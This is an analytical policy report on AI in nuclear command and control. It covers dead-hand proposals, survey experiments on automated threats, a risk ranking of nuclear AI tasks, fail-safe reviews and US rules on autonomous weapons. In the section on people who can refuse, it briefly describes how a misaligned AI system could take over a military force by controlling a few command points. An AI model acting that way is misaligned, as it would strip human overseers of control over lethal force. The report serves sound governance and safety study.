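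Lowther and McGiffin restated their case five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They pointed to China's rapid nuclear build-up, North Korea's growing arsenal, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, repeated nuclear threats and suspension of the New START arms treaty. They also wrote that nobody knows whether American NC3 would let a president make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate. These are good reasons to worry about an attack, and larger arsenals could destroy more command posts. But the case for an automatic system requires evidence that the United States could not retaliate afterwards, and a larger Chinese arsenal doesn't show that.

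The original proposal quickly drew criticism. A reply in War on the Rocks called it a "recipe for disaster" based on a misjudgment of the threats and too much faith in automation. Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College objected that removing people could lead to an accidental launch and an unintended war. In 2025 Lin wrote that no serious proposal had emerged to entrust a computer with the launch decision, so he evidently did not consider this one to be such a proposal.

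A rough calculation shows how reliable an automatic retaliation system would have to be. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on the leadership is 1 in 10,000 each year, and the system would deter half of these attacks. It would then prevent one nuclear war every 20,000 years on average. If it launched by mistake more often than that, it would cause more wars than it prevented. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it didn't, testers would need about 60,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch. Even if the chance of attack were 1 in 100 each year, they would need about 600 years.

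States can also prepare for the loss of their leaders without relying on a machine. They can name successors, keep command posts in the air and protect the radio links to submarines. Each British prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The commander who opens it can at least check whether the country has really been destroyed.

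### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

A threat deters only people who believe it, and a threat to use nuclear weapons first is hard to believe when the opponent could destroy the attacker in return. In the theory that Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed with 80,000 Hours, the side more willing to risk nuclear war usually wins a confrontation between two such states, whatever the balance of weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this kind of confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws away the steering wheel to show that he can't swerve. A leader who handed the launch decision to a computer would similarly be giving up the ability to back down.

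They tested whether this works with three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO attack. Participants in both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

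| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for a NATO attack | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
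| Expected chance of a launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed a NATO attack when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would decide. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent supported the attack, depending on the version. Automation didn't make participants feel significantly more threatened by Russia or more willing to pay for defence, perhaps because an explicit nuclear threat was alarming whether or not it was automated.

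The evidence is mixed for the theory that automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable. Only the first experiment found both effects, and it also had the strongest wording, in which participants were told that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence, the second group still found the automated threat more believable but was not significantly more willing to back down. The members of Parliament were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more believable.

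Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment didn't test them. The politicians also read both versions, so they could see what the researchers were comparing. The experiments therefore show that an automated threat might sometimes work, which is enough to tempt an aggressor. In a later article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state could use such a threat to shield an invasion.

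### Why a more credible threat can be more dangerous

An automated threat is more credible because its owner can't easily back out, but for the same reason the owner may be unable to stop a launch after a false alarm or a misunderstanding. Automation can therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it makes threats succeed more often.

Suppose NATO crosses Russia's red line in 47 of 100 similar crises when Putin controls the nuclear weapons, and Russia uses them in 30 per cent of those cases, or about 14 times. Now suppose automation reduces the crossings to 42 but raises the chance of nuclear use after a crossing to 42 per cent. There would be almost 18 nuclear attacks, even though NATO backed down more often. To keep the number at 14, automation would have to reduce the crossings to about 34. Any launches in crises where NATO never crossed the line would add to these totals.

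In theory, Russia could gain the credibility without the danger by announcing the system and secretly leaving it off. But if NATO suspected a bluff, Russia would have to prove that the system was on, perhaps with a public test, and any convincing proof would bring the danger back.

Orlando, by contrast, argues in RTVI's summary that no agreement can guarantee that states keep AI out of launch decisions, and that this uncertainty strengthens deterrence because an attacker may suspect that retaliation will be automatic and free of human hesitation. He compares this with the "madman theory", in which a leader benefits from seeming irrational. If he is right, a state can gain some of this deterrence without building an automated launch system, since its rivals can't be sure that it hasn't built one. The same suspicion would also frighten an opponent whose sensors had just picked up an ambiguous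 signal.

### Systems that the other side misreads

In a crisis, each side judges the other's intentions from what its forces do. Lin explains that people usually can't tell why an advanced machine-learning system produced a particular result by examining the numbers inside it. If such a system acted, its owner might be unable to explain the action, and the opponent might mistake an error for a deliberate step towards nuclear war. States should therefore keep these systems away from actions that an opponent could read as preparation for a nuclear attack.

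Lin gives the example of an AI authorised to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. Those satellites might also serve the other side's nuclear forces. That side could conclude that its ability to detect or answer a nuclear strike was under attack, even though the AI had no connection with nuclear weapons. *Waltzing into uncertainty*, an article on Russia, adds that states have different ideas of how deterrence works, so they may interpret the same behaviour differently.

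But human leaders are hard to read too, and some are deliberately ambiguous. A machine that followed a short, published rule might be more predictable than a frightened president. This objection succeeds against the broadest form of the argument, because Perimeter's fixed rules would have been easier to explain than a neural network's output. It doesn't answer the argument against machine learning, because the owner of a learning system may have no true explanation to offer, while a president can telephone an opponent, explain what happened and change course after hearing the answer.

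### People who can refuse

Someone at the top of a military command may give a disastrous order, or a hacker may forge one. Soldiers lower down can question it, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. Machines built to obey will carry it out at once, so replacing the soldiers removes a safeguard, even if the machines do everything else better.

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) applies this argument to armed forces as a whole. He describes a drone formation in which one lead machine turns a broad order into individual attacks. If machines also replaced the people above it, layer by layer, the whole force would eventually depend on one person at the top. An outside hacker, a leader planning a coup or a misaligned AI system (one pursuing aims its makers did not intend) would then need to gain control of only a few points instead of persuading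 thousands of people.

Nuclear forces already give a handful of people control over overwhelming violence. Torges sorts the protections nuclear states have developed into three kinds. Integrity of command verifies that an order is genuine, for example with codes. Containment limits how much of the force any one failure can reach. Soundness of command checks the order itself, by requiring a second person's agreement or allowing subordinates to refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. He expects states to invest readily in the first two, which protect the commander's control, and to resist the third, which limits it.

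The American launch system, whose crews check only that an order is authentic, supports his claim, but it also supports the best objection to the argument. Two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch its missiles, so at least four would have to refuse to prevent a launch. If each crew independently had a one-in-ten chance of refusing, they would prevent a launch about once in 2,200 attempts. On a submarine, where four people have to take part, a launch would be stopped 34 per cent of the time if each person had the same chance of refusing, but other submarines could still fire. An AI programmed to reject illegal orders might refuse more reliably than any of these people.

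An AI might refuse an order, but whoever controlled the software could remove that refusal from every copy at once, which would be harder to do with thousands of officers. The objection is right about launch crews, but the people best placed to object work earlier in the process. An officer in Colorado can say that the data look wrong, and a general on the conference call can ask why the president wants to strike now. Replacing those people with software would remove more protection than replacing a crew in a silo.

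### Restraint that an opponent can see

A state that fears a hasty or automatic launch by its rival has reason to keep its own forces ready to fire quickly. If the rival shows that people still decide whether to launch and can safely wait, that reason should weaken, which could make both states safer.

A rival may be reassured by a state's restraint and still automate its own nuclear systems. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no public commitment to human control. Lin doubts that inspections could establish whether a state was keeping such a promise, because inspectors would have to examine the code a computer is running to know what it does, and a determined state could disguise that code.

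Restraint on machine launch, however, doesn't depend on the rival doing the same. Two drone fleets may each gain by reacting faster, but a state with a secure second-strike force gains little by copying an opponent's automatic retaliation. If Russia automated its response and the United States did likewise, the American system would stop no Russian missiles and would add a second machine that could start a war by mistake. Reciprocity matters more for AI that finds submarines or mobile launchers, because a state that declines to develop it remains exposed to a rival that does.

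Reassuring an opponent is harder, because it can't see the software and may not believe a promise about it. Forces that plainly don't need to launch quickly are better evidence, since an opponent can observe submarines leaving port or a state closing its silos.

### From launch to advice and warning

A state could ban machines from launching nuclear weapons and still leave its president with no independent basis for the decision. Lin imagines a chain in which AI processes the satellite and radar data, assesses the attack and makes a confident recommendation. A person gives the final order, so the state has complied with its ban, but everything that person knows about the attack came from the AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) interviewed 32 experts for a study prompted by a similar concern, that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient if new technology corrupts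 the information people rely on. SIPRI adds that states broadly agree on keeping human control but have not defined which actions it covers.

Some of the arguments for restraint, including the one about opacity, also apply to these earlier stages. SIPRI warns that a recommendation whose reasoning nobody can inspect may bias a leader towards acting, even if the opponent never learns that an AI produced it. The ability of people to refuse also matters in warning and advice, wherever software replaces people who could have objected. The argument from irreversible error applies there only when nobody has time to check the output. Officers can correct a flawed intelligence summary the next morning, but under launch on warning a leader may order a strike in response to a false alarm before anyone can correct it.

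The ability to wait is mainly a reason to ban machine launch. It also weakens the case for rushing AI into warning systems, but it is not a reason to reject AI in planning that takes months. Visible restraint is hardly relevant to AI advice, because a rival can't see which software a president's staff uses.

Extending a ban too far would also sacrifice some benefits. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if states understood its risks better. RUSI sees AI's main value in helping people think through escalation and bargaining under uncertainty. An analyst with a month to prepare could use AI to find a diplomatic option that everyone else had missed, then check it with colleagues, but a president with six minutes would not have time for this and might be worse off with more to read. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI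 doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could flood leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about the stages before the order. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, the speaker in favour of AI argued that it was suitable for almost all of NC3, though she admitted exaggerating a little for the occasion. Even she made an exception for automated authority to release nuclear weapons without human oversight.

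## Deciding which nuclear tasks AI may perform

Staff at nuclear commands almost certainly write reports on word processors that suggest the next word, and nobody objects to that use of AI, but hardly anyone wants AI to order a launch. Herbert Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that most serious proposals fall between these extremes, and he offers five principles for judging them.

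### Five principles and six tests

Lin's first principle is that people remain the most important part of nuclear command. He prefers "meaningful human control" to "in the loop" because it at least raises the question of what the people are supposed to do. His second principle is to judge an AI system together with the forces it serves. The same warning program is more dangerous in a state that might launch on warning than in one that would wait. Third, states should not rely on treaties to restrain a rival's AI, since they could not verify compliance. Fourth, each state can still limit its own use of AI. Fifth, AI can sometimes strengthen human control. For example, the Pentagon continuously checks the people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as debt, heavy drinking and security violations, and software could flag records for a person to examine.

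For the fourth principle, Lin proposes six tests. A use is less risky if mistakes would do little harm, if companies already do something similar, if people have time to review the output, if they can compare it with a known right answer, if the rest of the system works without the AI, and if something independent can limit the damage from a failure. Software that forecasts when a part will break seems to pass all six.

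Lin would weigh the tests together, so that a use makes more sense the more of them it passes. Simple counting is too lenient, because a use could pass every test except time for review, which matters most in the minutes before a nuclear decision. A stricter rule would exclude any use, whatever its other merits, in which an error could help start a nuclear war before anyone had time to catch it.

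### The tasks from least to most dangerous

| Task | Possible gain | How an error could lead to a launch | Can people catch it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Crews replace parts before they fail | A missed fault disables a sensor or radio in a crisis | Usually, through routine inspections | Allow |
| Network defence | Faster detection of intruders | Software cuts a healthy link, and officers take the silence for an attack | Yes, if a backup link stays open | Allow with conditions |
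| Intelligence analysis | Analysts search far more images and messages | A false report of enemy preparations makes a later false alarm look real | Over days, but rarely in minutes | Allow with conditions |
| Early warning | Fewer false tracks | A false attack reaches the leader as a confident assessment | Only with separate sensor data | Allow with conditions |
| War planning and targeting | Better routes and faster recalculation | A flawed option stays in the leader's book until a crisis | Over months, but rarely in minutes | Allow in peacetime, but exclude choosing targets in a crisis |
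| Advice to the leader | Options that tired staff might miss | A bad recommendation goes straight to the person deciding | Rarely | Exclude in a crisis, but allow in exercises |
| Transmission of orders | Messages get past jamming | A message bypasses someone who would have objected | Codes expose a forged order, but not a missing person | Allow a choice of approved routes, but exclude writing or authenticating orders |
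| Control of delivery vehicles | No need for a radio link | An armed vehicle strays, or an opponent takes it for an attack | Rarely, once it is out of contact | Exclude uncrewed patrols with nuclear weapons |
| Launch | Speed, or retaliation after the leader's death | The error is itself a launch | No | Exclude |

In a report published by the Federation of American Scientists in January 2026, Hays sorts nuclear uses of AI into three levels of risk, and his ranking mostly matches this order. He puts routine monitoring of warning sensors in the lowest level, which seems too low for software that reports on the health of sensors during an alarm. If the software wrongly reports that a faulty radar is healthy, officers will give more weight to the radar's false alarm. Such software should therefore meet the same conditions as the warning system.

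In network defence, an intruder may spread faster than a person can respond. Software can safely isolate an office computer without human approval. It should be able to cut a warning or command link only if a physically separate backup is already working, and the screens at both ends should show that the command itself closed the link. The software should never strike back. Hays gives his highest risk rating to software that detects deception and automatically triggers retaliation.

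SIPRI distinguishes puzzles, which more data can solve, from mysteries such as an opponent's intentions. Intelligence software is better at puzzles. It can count the missile trucks that have left a garrison, but its guess about why they left is much less reliable, and nobody may ever learn the right answer. Analysts should therefore be able to trace each AI-generated claim to an image or message, and no report should include a machine's estimate of what an enemy intends. Analysts should also label AI summaries so that nobody mistakes one for a second source.

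American early-warning radars filtered their signals automatically around 1960, and by the 1970s satellites used software to recognise the heat of a missile, so a complete ban on automation in early warning would remove tools that crews have long relied on. Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the false attack of November 1979 for a real one, because a realistic exercise contains the data that a real attack would produce. An AI reading the corrupted display would have made this mistake, but one connected directly to the satellites and radars would have detected no launches. The example is therefore a weak reason for keeping AI out of early warning altogether.

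Using AI for planning is much safer in peacetime, when officers have months to recalculate a missile's route or question a target. Hays also sees a use for AI after an attack, in estimating which forces survived. But a hiding submarine may be as silent as a sunken one. If the software reported half the submarines lost, a president might fire the rest while there was still time. The display should show when each submarine last made contact, without indicating whether it survived.

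Hays thinks AI could model an opponent's reactions during a crisis and suggest options that advisers had overlooked. In wargames, language models gave different advice when the same scenario was repeated or presented in another language, so a leader with minutes to decide should not depend on them. Staff can instead run the models before a crisis and add their good ideas to the leader's prepared options.

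Orders need protection from misrouting as well as forgery. Hays warns that software that chooses new communication routes could leave out key decision-makers and unintentionally shift authority to others. Engineers can prevent this by approving in advance a set of routes that each include everyone who has to take part. AI should also be kept out of the electronic locks on nuclear warheads, which designers deliberately made slow to leave time for a last human check.

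A ballistic missile steers itself, but people choose its target and when to launch it. Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly go further by operating autonomously once deployed. Its owner might be unable to recall it after a ceasefire, and a navy that found it near a port would not know whether it was lost or attacking. These risks remain even if, as a supporter could argue, a slow weapon meant for retaliation gives nobody a reason to hurry.

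### Conventional AI that threatens nuclear forces

Like AI that tracks submarines, AI that finds mobile launchers could push the state that owns them towards early nuclear use, even if the AI has no control over nuclear weapons. Suppose a launcher spends 60 minutes at each hiding place, and a satellite photographs it at a random moment during its stay. If analysts need 45 minutes to find it in the images and a conventional missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, the launcher will always have left. If AI finds it in five minutes, the missile arrives 25 minutes after the photograph, and the launcher will still be there 58 per cent of the time.

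The owner could move the launcher every 30 minutes, which would cut that figure to 17 per cent but exhaust the crew and put the vehicle on the road more often. It could also load the warheads early, let local commanders launch, or fire before the attack arrived. The attacker would detect some of these precautions by satellite and might interpret them as preparations for a first strike.

States worry about such weapons even before the weapons work well. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites Chinese researchers who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared technology for tracking mobile launchers. It also cites a 2024 report from an American nuclear laboratory that proposed putting missiles on roads because AI and better sensors might expose submarines. SIPRI considers the smaller forces of India,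 Pakistan and North Korea more exposed than large and varied arsenals, which it expects to remain fairly secure for now because an attacker would have to destroy hardened and scattered targets almost simultaneously. Even so, it thinks fear of advanced American conventional weapons has probably contributed to China's nuclear build-up.

A state may also try to stop missiles before they leave the ground by hacking, jamming or bombing. Planners call this "left of launch". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the phrase to a 2014 memo between the US Army and Navy chiefs. It reports that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict launches and identify what to disable beforehand. Stopping a missile before launch is clearly attractive if North Korea is about to fire one and the defender is short of interceptors.

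However, a hacker usually has to get into the network in peacetime. If the missiles' owner discovers the intrusion, it can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. An owner that suspects its missiles may later fail to launch also has a reason to use them early. Software that predicts launches adds another danger, because the fuel trucks and troop movements it detects may be part of an exercise. If a state attacked pre-emptively on every prediction, and four in five predictions were right, one attack in five would hit a state that had not been about to fire.

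Many states use the same satellites, command posts or missiles for nuclear and conventional war, so an attack on conventional forces can look like an attack on nuclear forces. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan. Su and colleagues describe these missiles as having AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike targeted the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to the Pakistani prime minister said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this time pressure gives Pakistan an incentive to use more AI to respond faster. But faster software could track the missile and still not show whether its warhead was nuclear.

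Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the air attacks that could justify nuclear use. Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons. Such strikes don't always lead to nuclear war, but these cases are weak evidence of what a state would do if it were losing many of its radars and launchers at once.

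A government can reduce the danger by requiring its leader to approve any conventional attack on another nuclear power's launchers, warning radars, or command posts shared by nuclear and conventional forces. Its targeting software should mark those sites so that a field commander cannot approve a strike on them by accident. An enemy might shelter ordinary headquarters beside nuclear ones, but the leader could still order a strike after considering the risk.

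### What is known of current practice

There is little public evidence about AI in NC3, even for the United States. In 2025 Strategic Command promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The word "informing" could extend the promise to warning and advice, but the command did not specify which actions were critical. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that in August 2026 the command's new head, Admiral Richard Correll, described modernising NC3 and integrating AI as parts of the same broad effort. His description doesn't establish that AI is going into NC3 itself.

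Other accounts suggest slow progress. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although AI is entering NC3 cybersecurity. Hays found no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical points of nuclear decision-making. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, warns that AI is already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, among which it counts supporting intelligence, targeting and cyber work. These accounts are compatible if AI reaches nuclear decisions mainly by the indirect routes that worry Shanahan.

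China and Russia disclose much less. China is building a layered warning network of radars and satellites, but Su and colleagues report that nobody has yet directly linked AI to it. A retired Chinese missile officer wrote in 2020 that China could respond within minutes, before an enemy's weapons landed, but he did not describe the software involved. For Russia, Su and colleagues rely largely on Western studies, which find that Russian experts broadly favour human control, but expert opinion is poor evidence of what a secret system does. The lack of reports about AI in Chinese or Russian NC3 therefore doesn't show that there is none.

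### How a fail-safe review works

A government can examine its own systems without waiting for its rivals to disclose theirs. In a fail-safe review, reviewers look for ways in which nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants such reviews to be comprehensive, independent and periodic. U.S. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered one in 1990, chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Only a government can give reviewers access to secret information, but the reviewers should come from outside the command they are examining.

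Reviewers can start from an unwanted launch and work backwards. They ask which fault, false belief or intruder could cause it, list the barriers meant to stop each one, and look for any single failure that would defeat several barriers. They then test the barriers with crews and equipment and report to someone with the authority and budget to order repairs.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that technicians can test a technology adequately. Because systems may not behave as designed, reviewers need an inventory of every AI program that can influence a nuclear decision, including those outside NC3. To check whether human judgement remains central, they would have to watch officers work under time pressure and see whether the officers ever overrule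 the software. If technicians cannot test AI adequately, no approval can be permanent. When developers update a program every month, a review every few years will mostly assess versions that are no longer in use, so a standing team should recheck each important change.

The reviewers also need a wider range of expertise. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that most people who build advanced AI don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officers don't understand advanced AI. Even a team with both kinds of expertise could miss a flaw in a commercial model if the supplier refused to let the team inspect it. In that case, the government should not use the model for any task where such a flaw could matter.

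### A worked decision: summarising warning data for the president

Suppose Strategic Command, hoping to save a minute of briefing, asks for a language model that reads satellite, radar and intelligence data during an alarm and summarises it for the president in a few sentences. The Defense Innovation Unit has asked companies for similar technology in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request with a deadline of 24 September 2026. The AI would combine such data on space and missile threats and display results within five seconds, along with its reasoning, a confidence score and the origin of the data. Its alerts could go to an analyst or directly into an automated process. The request doesn't mention nuclear warning, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project as an aid to missile defence.

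The reviewers first limit the tool's output to what the sensors and intelligence sources have found. They rule out recommendations and any statement that the country is under attack because, as Agahi argues, judging whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that AI may lack.

The model could omit that a radar should have detected the missiles by now but hasn't. It could also count one satellite report twice because two commands forwarded it, or change "possible" to "probable". The president would be unlikely to notice any of these mistakes without seeing the original data.

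Checking the summary uses up the time the summary was meant to save. If an officer needs 15 seconds to compare each of eight claims with its source, the check takes two minutes, one minute more than the summary saved. Four officers could check two claims each in 30 seconds, but someone would still have to read the full data to find what the model left out.

The tool does well on three of Lin's six tests. Companies already use similar software, officers can compare each claim with the sensor data, and human briefers can take over if the tool fails. It does not pass the other three, because the stakes are extreme, there is too little time for review, and nobody can recall a missile launched in response to a bad summary.

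The command's best argument is that human briefers also make mistakes. Suppose that in a trial of 2,000 recorded and simulated alarms, the model distorts an important fact ten times and the briefers do so 40 times. The briefers can still correct one another on the conference call, while every copy of the model may make the same mistake. A fixed screen listing what each sensor has and hasn't detected would save much of the same time without a language model.

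The reviewers therefore exclude the tool from the president's screen and the conference call during an alarm. They allow the officers who assess the warning to use it beside the original data if every sentence in its summaries links to its source and the officers regularly practise without the tool. Staff may also use it for the president's routine briefings, which they have hours to check. The command could apply again if the government gave up launch on warning, because officers would then have time to check each summary before the president acted on it.

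## Writing the limits into national rules and contracts

If reviewers keep a language model off the president's screen, the next commander can still ask for it, so a lasting limit needs a rule that binds that commander. The value of such a rule depends on whom it binds, who can set it aside, and who would find out if somebody broke it.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Who can waive or change it | Who would know of a breach |
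|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons | The armed forces and the rest of the Pentagon | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the department's leaders can rewrite the whole text | Officials inside the Pentagon |
| Presidential memorandum of June 2026 | Military and intelligence agencies | The president | The agencies and the White House |
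| Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act | The executive branch | Congress | The nuclear commands, and Congress if they tell it |
| Senate committee's text for 2027 | The Pentagon, if the text becomes law | Congress | Pentagon testers and anyone with access to the incident records |
| A supplier's contract | The Pentagon and the company | Both parties together, though the Pentagon can also change supplier | The company, if it can see how the military uses its model |

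### Directive 3000.09 as a procedure

To buy the drone that searches for radars for six hours, an armed service needs senior approval twice, because the drone selects its own targets. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it before the service fields it.

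The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the service to establish "sufficient confidence", through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, that the drone will work as expected and finish its attacks within the area and time the commander intended. A drone that can't do this must stop or ask the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the display and switch functions off, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data. Lawyers check the weapon against the law of war. These demands overlap with several of the six conditions for human control, but the directive contains no numbers, such as how many failures are compatible with sufficient confidence.

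A ship's automatic gun is exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises it and it fires only at objects, not people, to stop urgent or massed attacks. The same exemption covers the defence of bases and of deployed drones. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, so a service could avoid the review by describing its weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. The directive calls for officials to document every exemption before development and again before fielding, and an inspector should start with those documents.

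The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system, so it leaves out software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. That would bring target recommendations under senior review, though three officials would hardly have time to examine every update to every program.

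Software updates already complicate weapons reviews. If the service retrained its drone to attack lorries as well as radars, its targets would differ substantially from those the officials approved, and it would need a new review. A change that makes the drone slightly quicker to classify a radar might not require one. The service has to decide whether a new review is needed each time it changes the software.

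The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. A weapon could therefore be lawful in principle and still reach combat before anyone outside the service that wanted it had examined its tests. The public would probably not hear of it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that after the 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

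Before that revision, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, although the directive dated from 2012 (*Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). Perhaps nobody had built a weapon that needed it, or the services had designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, which is the main weakness of a rule that only insiders can check.

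### The memorandum of June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the secretary of war to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. Yearly reviews suit software that changes every month, but each one is also a chance to relax the rules. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not mention human judgement over the use of force, so the Pentagon could keep that phrase in the directive or drop it.

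The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of its 2023 directive by early December 2026, though it could have issued one quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Until a new text appears, outsiders can hold the department only to the 2023 version. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Pete Hegseth in June which safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and how the department would stop an enemy from manipulating autonomous weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians. A revised directive should answer both questions.

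Trump also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in 2024, and its associated guidance. That guidance had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. The prohibition has lapsed unless the memorandum's classified annex or another order restores it. Strategic Command made a similar promise in 2025, but a command's promise is easier to withdraw than a presidential order.

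The civil-liberties group EPIC described the change in its headline, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The headline is fair about the nuclear prohibition, but the memorandum still requires testing and systems that people can monitor and correct, and it keeps commanders accountable at every level. Nobody can enforce these requirements in court, because the memorandum expressly creates no legal rights.

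### What Congress has passed and what it is considering

In section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Because this is a statute, a president can't rescind it. The section covers the checks that prove an order is genuine, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. However, it only states a policy, and doesn't set a test that systems must pass or provide for an inspector to apply one. It also doesn't mention the warnings and advice a president would use to make the decision.

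The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the defence act for 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would turn the directive's review process into law, so a secretary could no longer abolish it. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds that people must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails. The system must also keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

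Those records would be most useful after a bad strike, when investigators could use them to see whether the software had relied on an old database entry or misread a new image. The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters. If a crew stops a drone just before it attacks a friendly vehicle, other units could learn of the fault before it kills anyone. But crews will report near misses only if reporting doesn't lead to punishment, and the repository will not include those that nobody noticed.

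The Pentagon's office of operational testing would have to confirm that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The requirement would achieve little if the office could test only a third as much as before.

The committee's draft prohibits using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would outlaw the American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. The draft would still allow AI to assess the warning, draft the strike options, choose the targets in each one and recommend an option to the president, as long as the president gave the order. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt that ban. A narrower ban that covered only choosing targets in a crisis would still allow AI in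 peacetime planning.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals.

The committee approved its draft in June by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. On 14 July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate won a majority of 50 to 46 but failed because such motions need 60 votes. Eight days later the House passed its own version by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House bill would also set up a programme to report and fix AI incidents, so some form of incident reporting has a good chance of surviving negotiations between the two chambers.

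In early December 2026 the bill was still not law, but the Pentagon was preparing to go ahead with its Autonomous Warfare Command either way. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a 30 November memo stating that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

Congress can enforce its rules without going to court. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate draft restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. Congress could enforce rules on human control the same way, by stopping an under secretary's travel until the Pentagon delivers its list of waivers and exempted weapons. This would work for late paperwork but not for unreported breaches.

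### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions from its terms, for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight.

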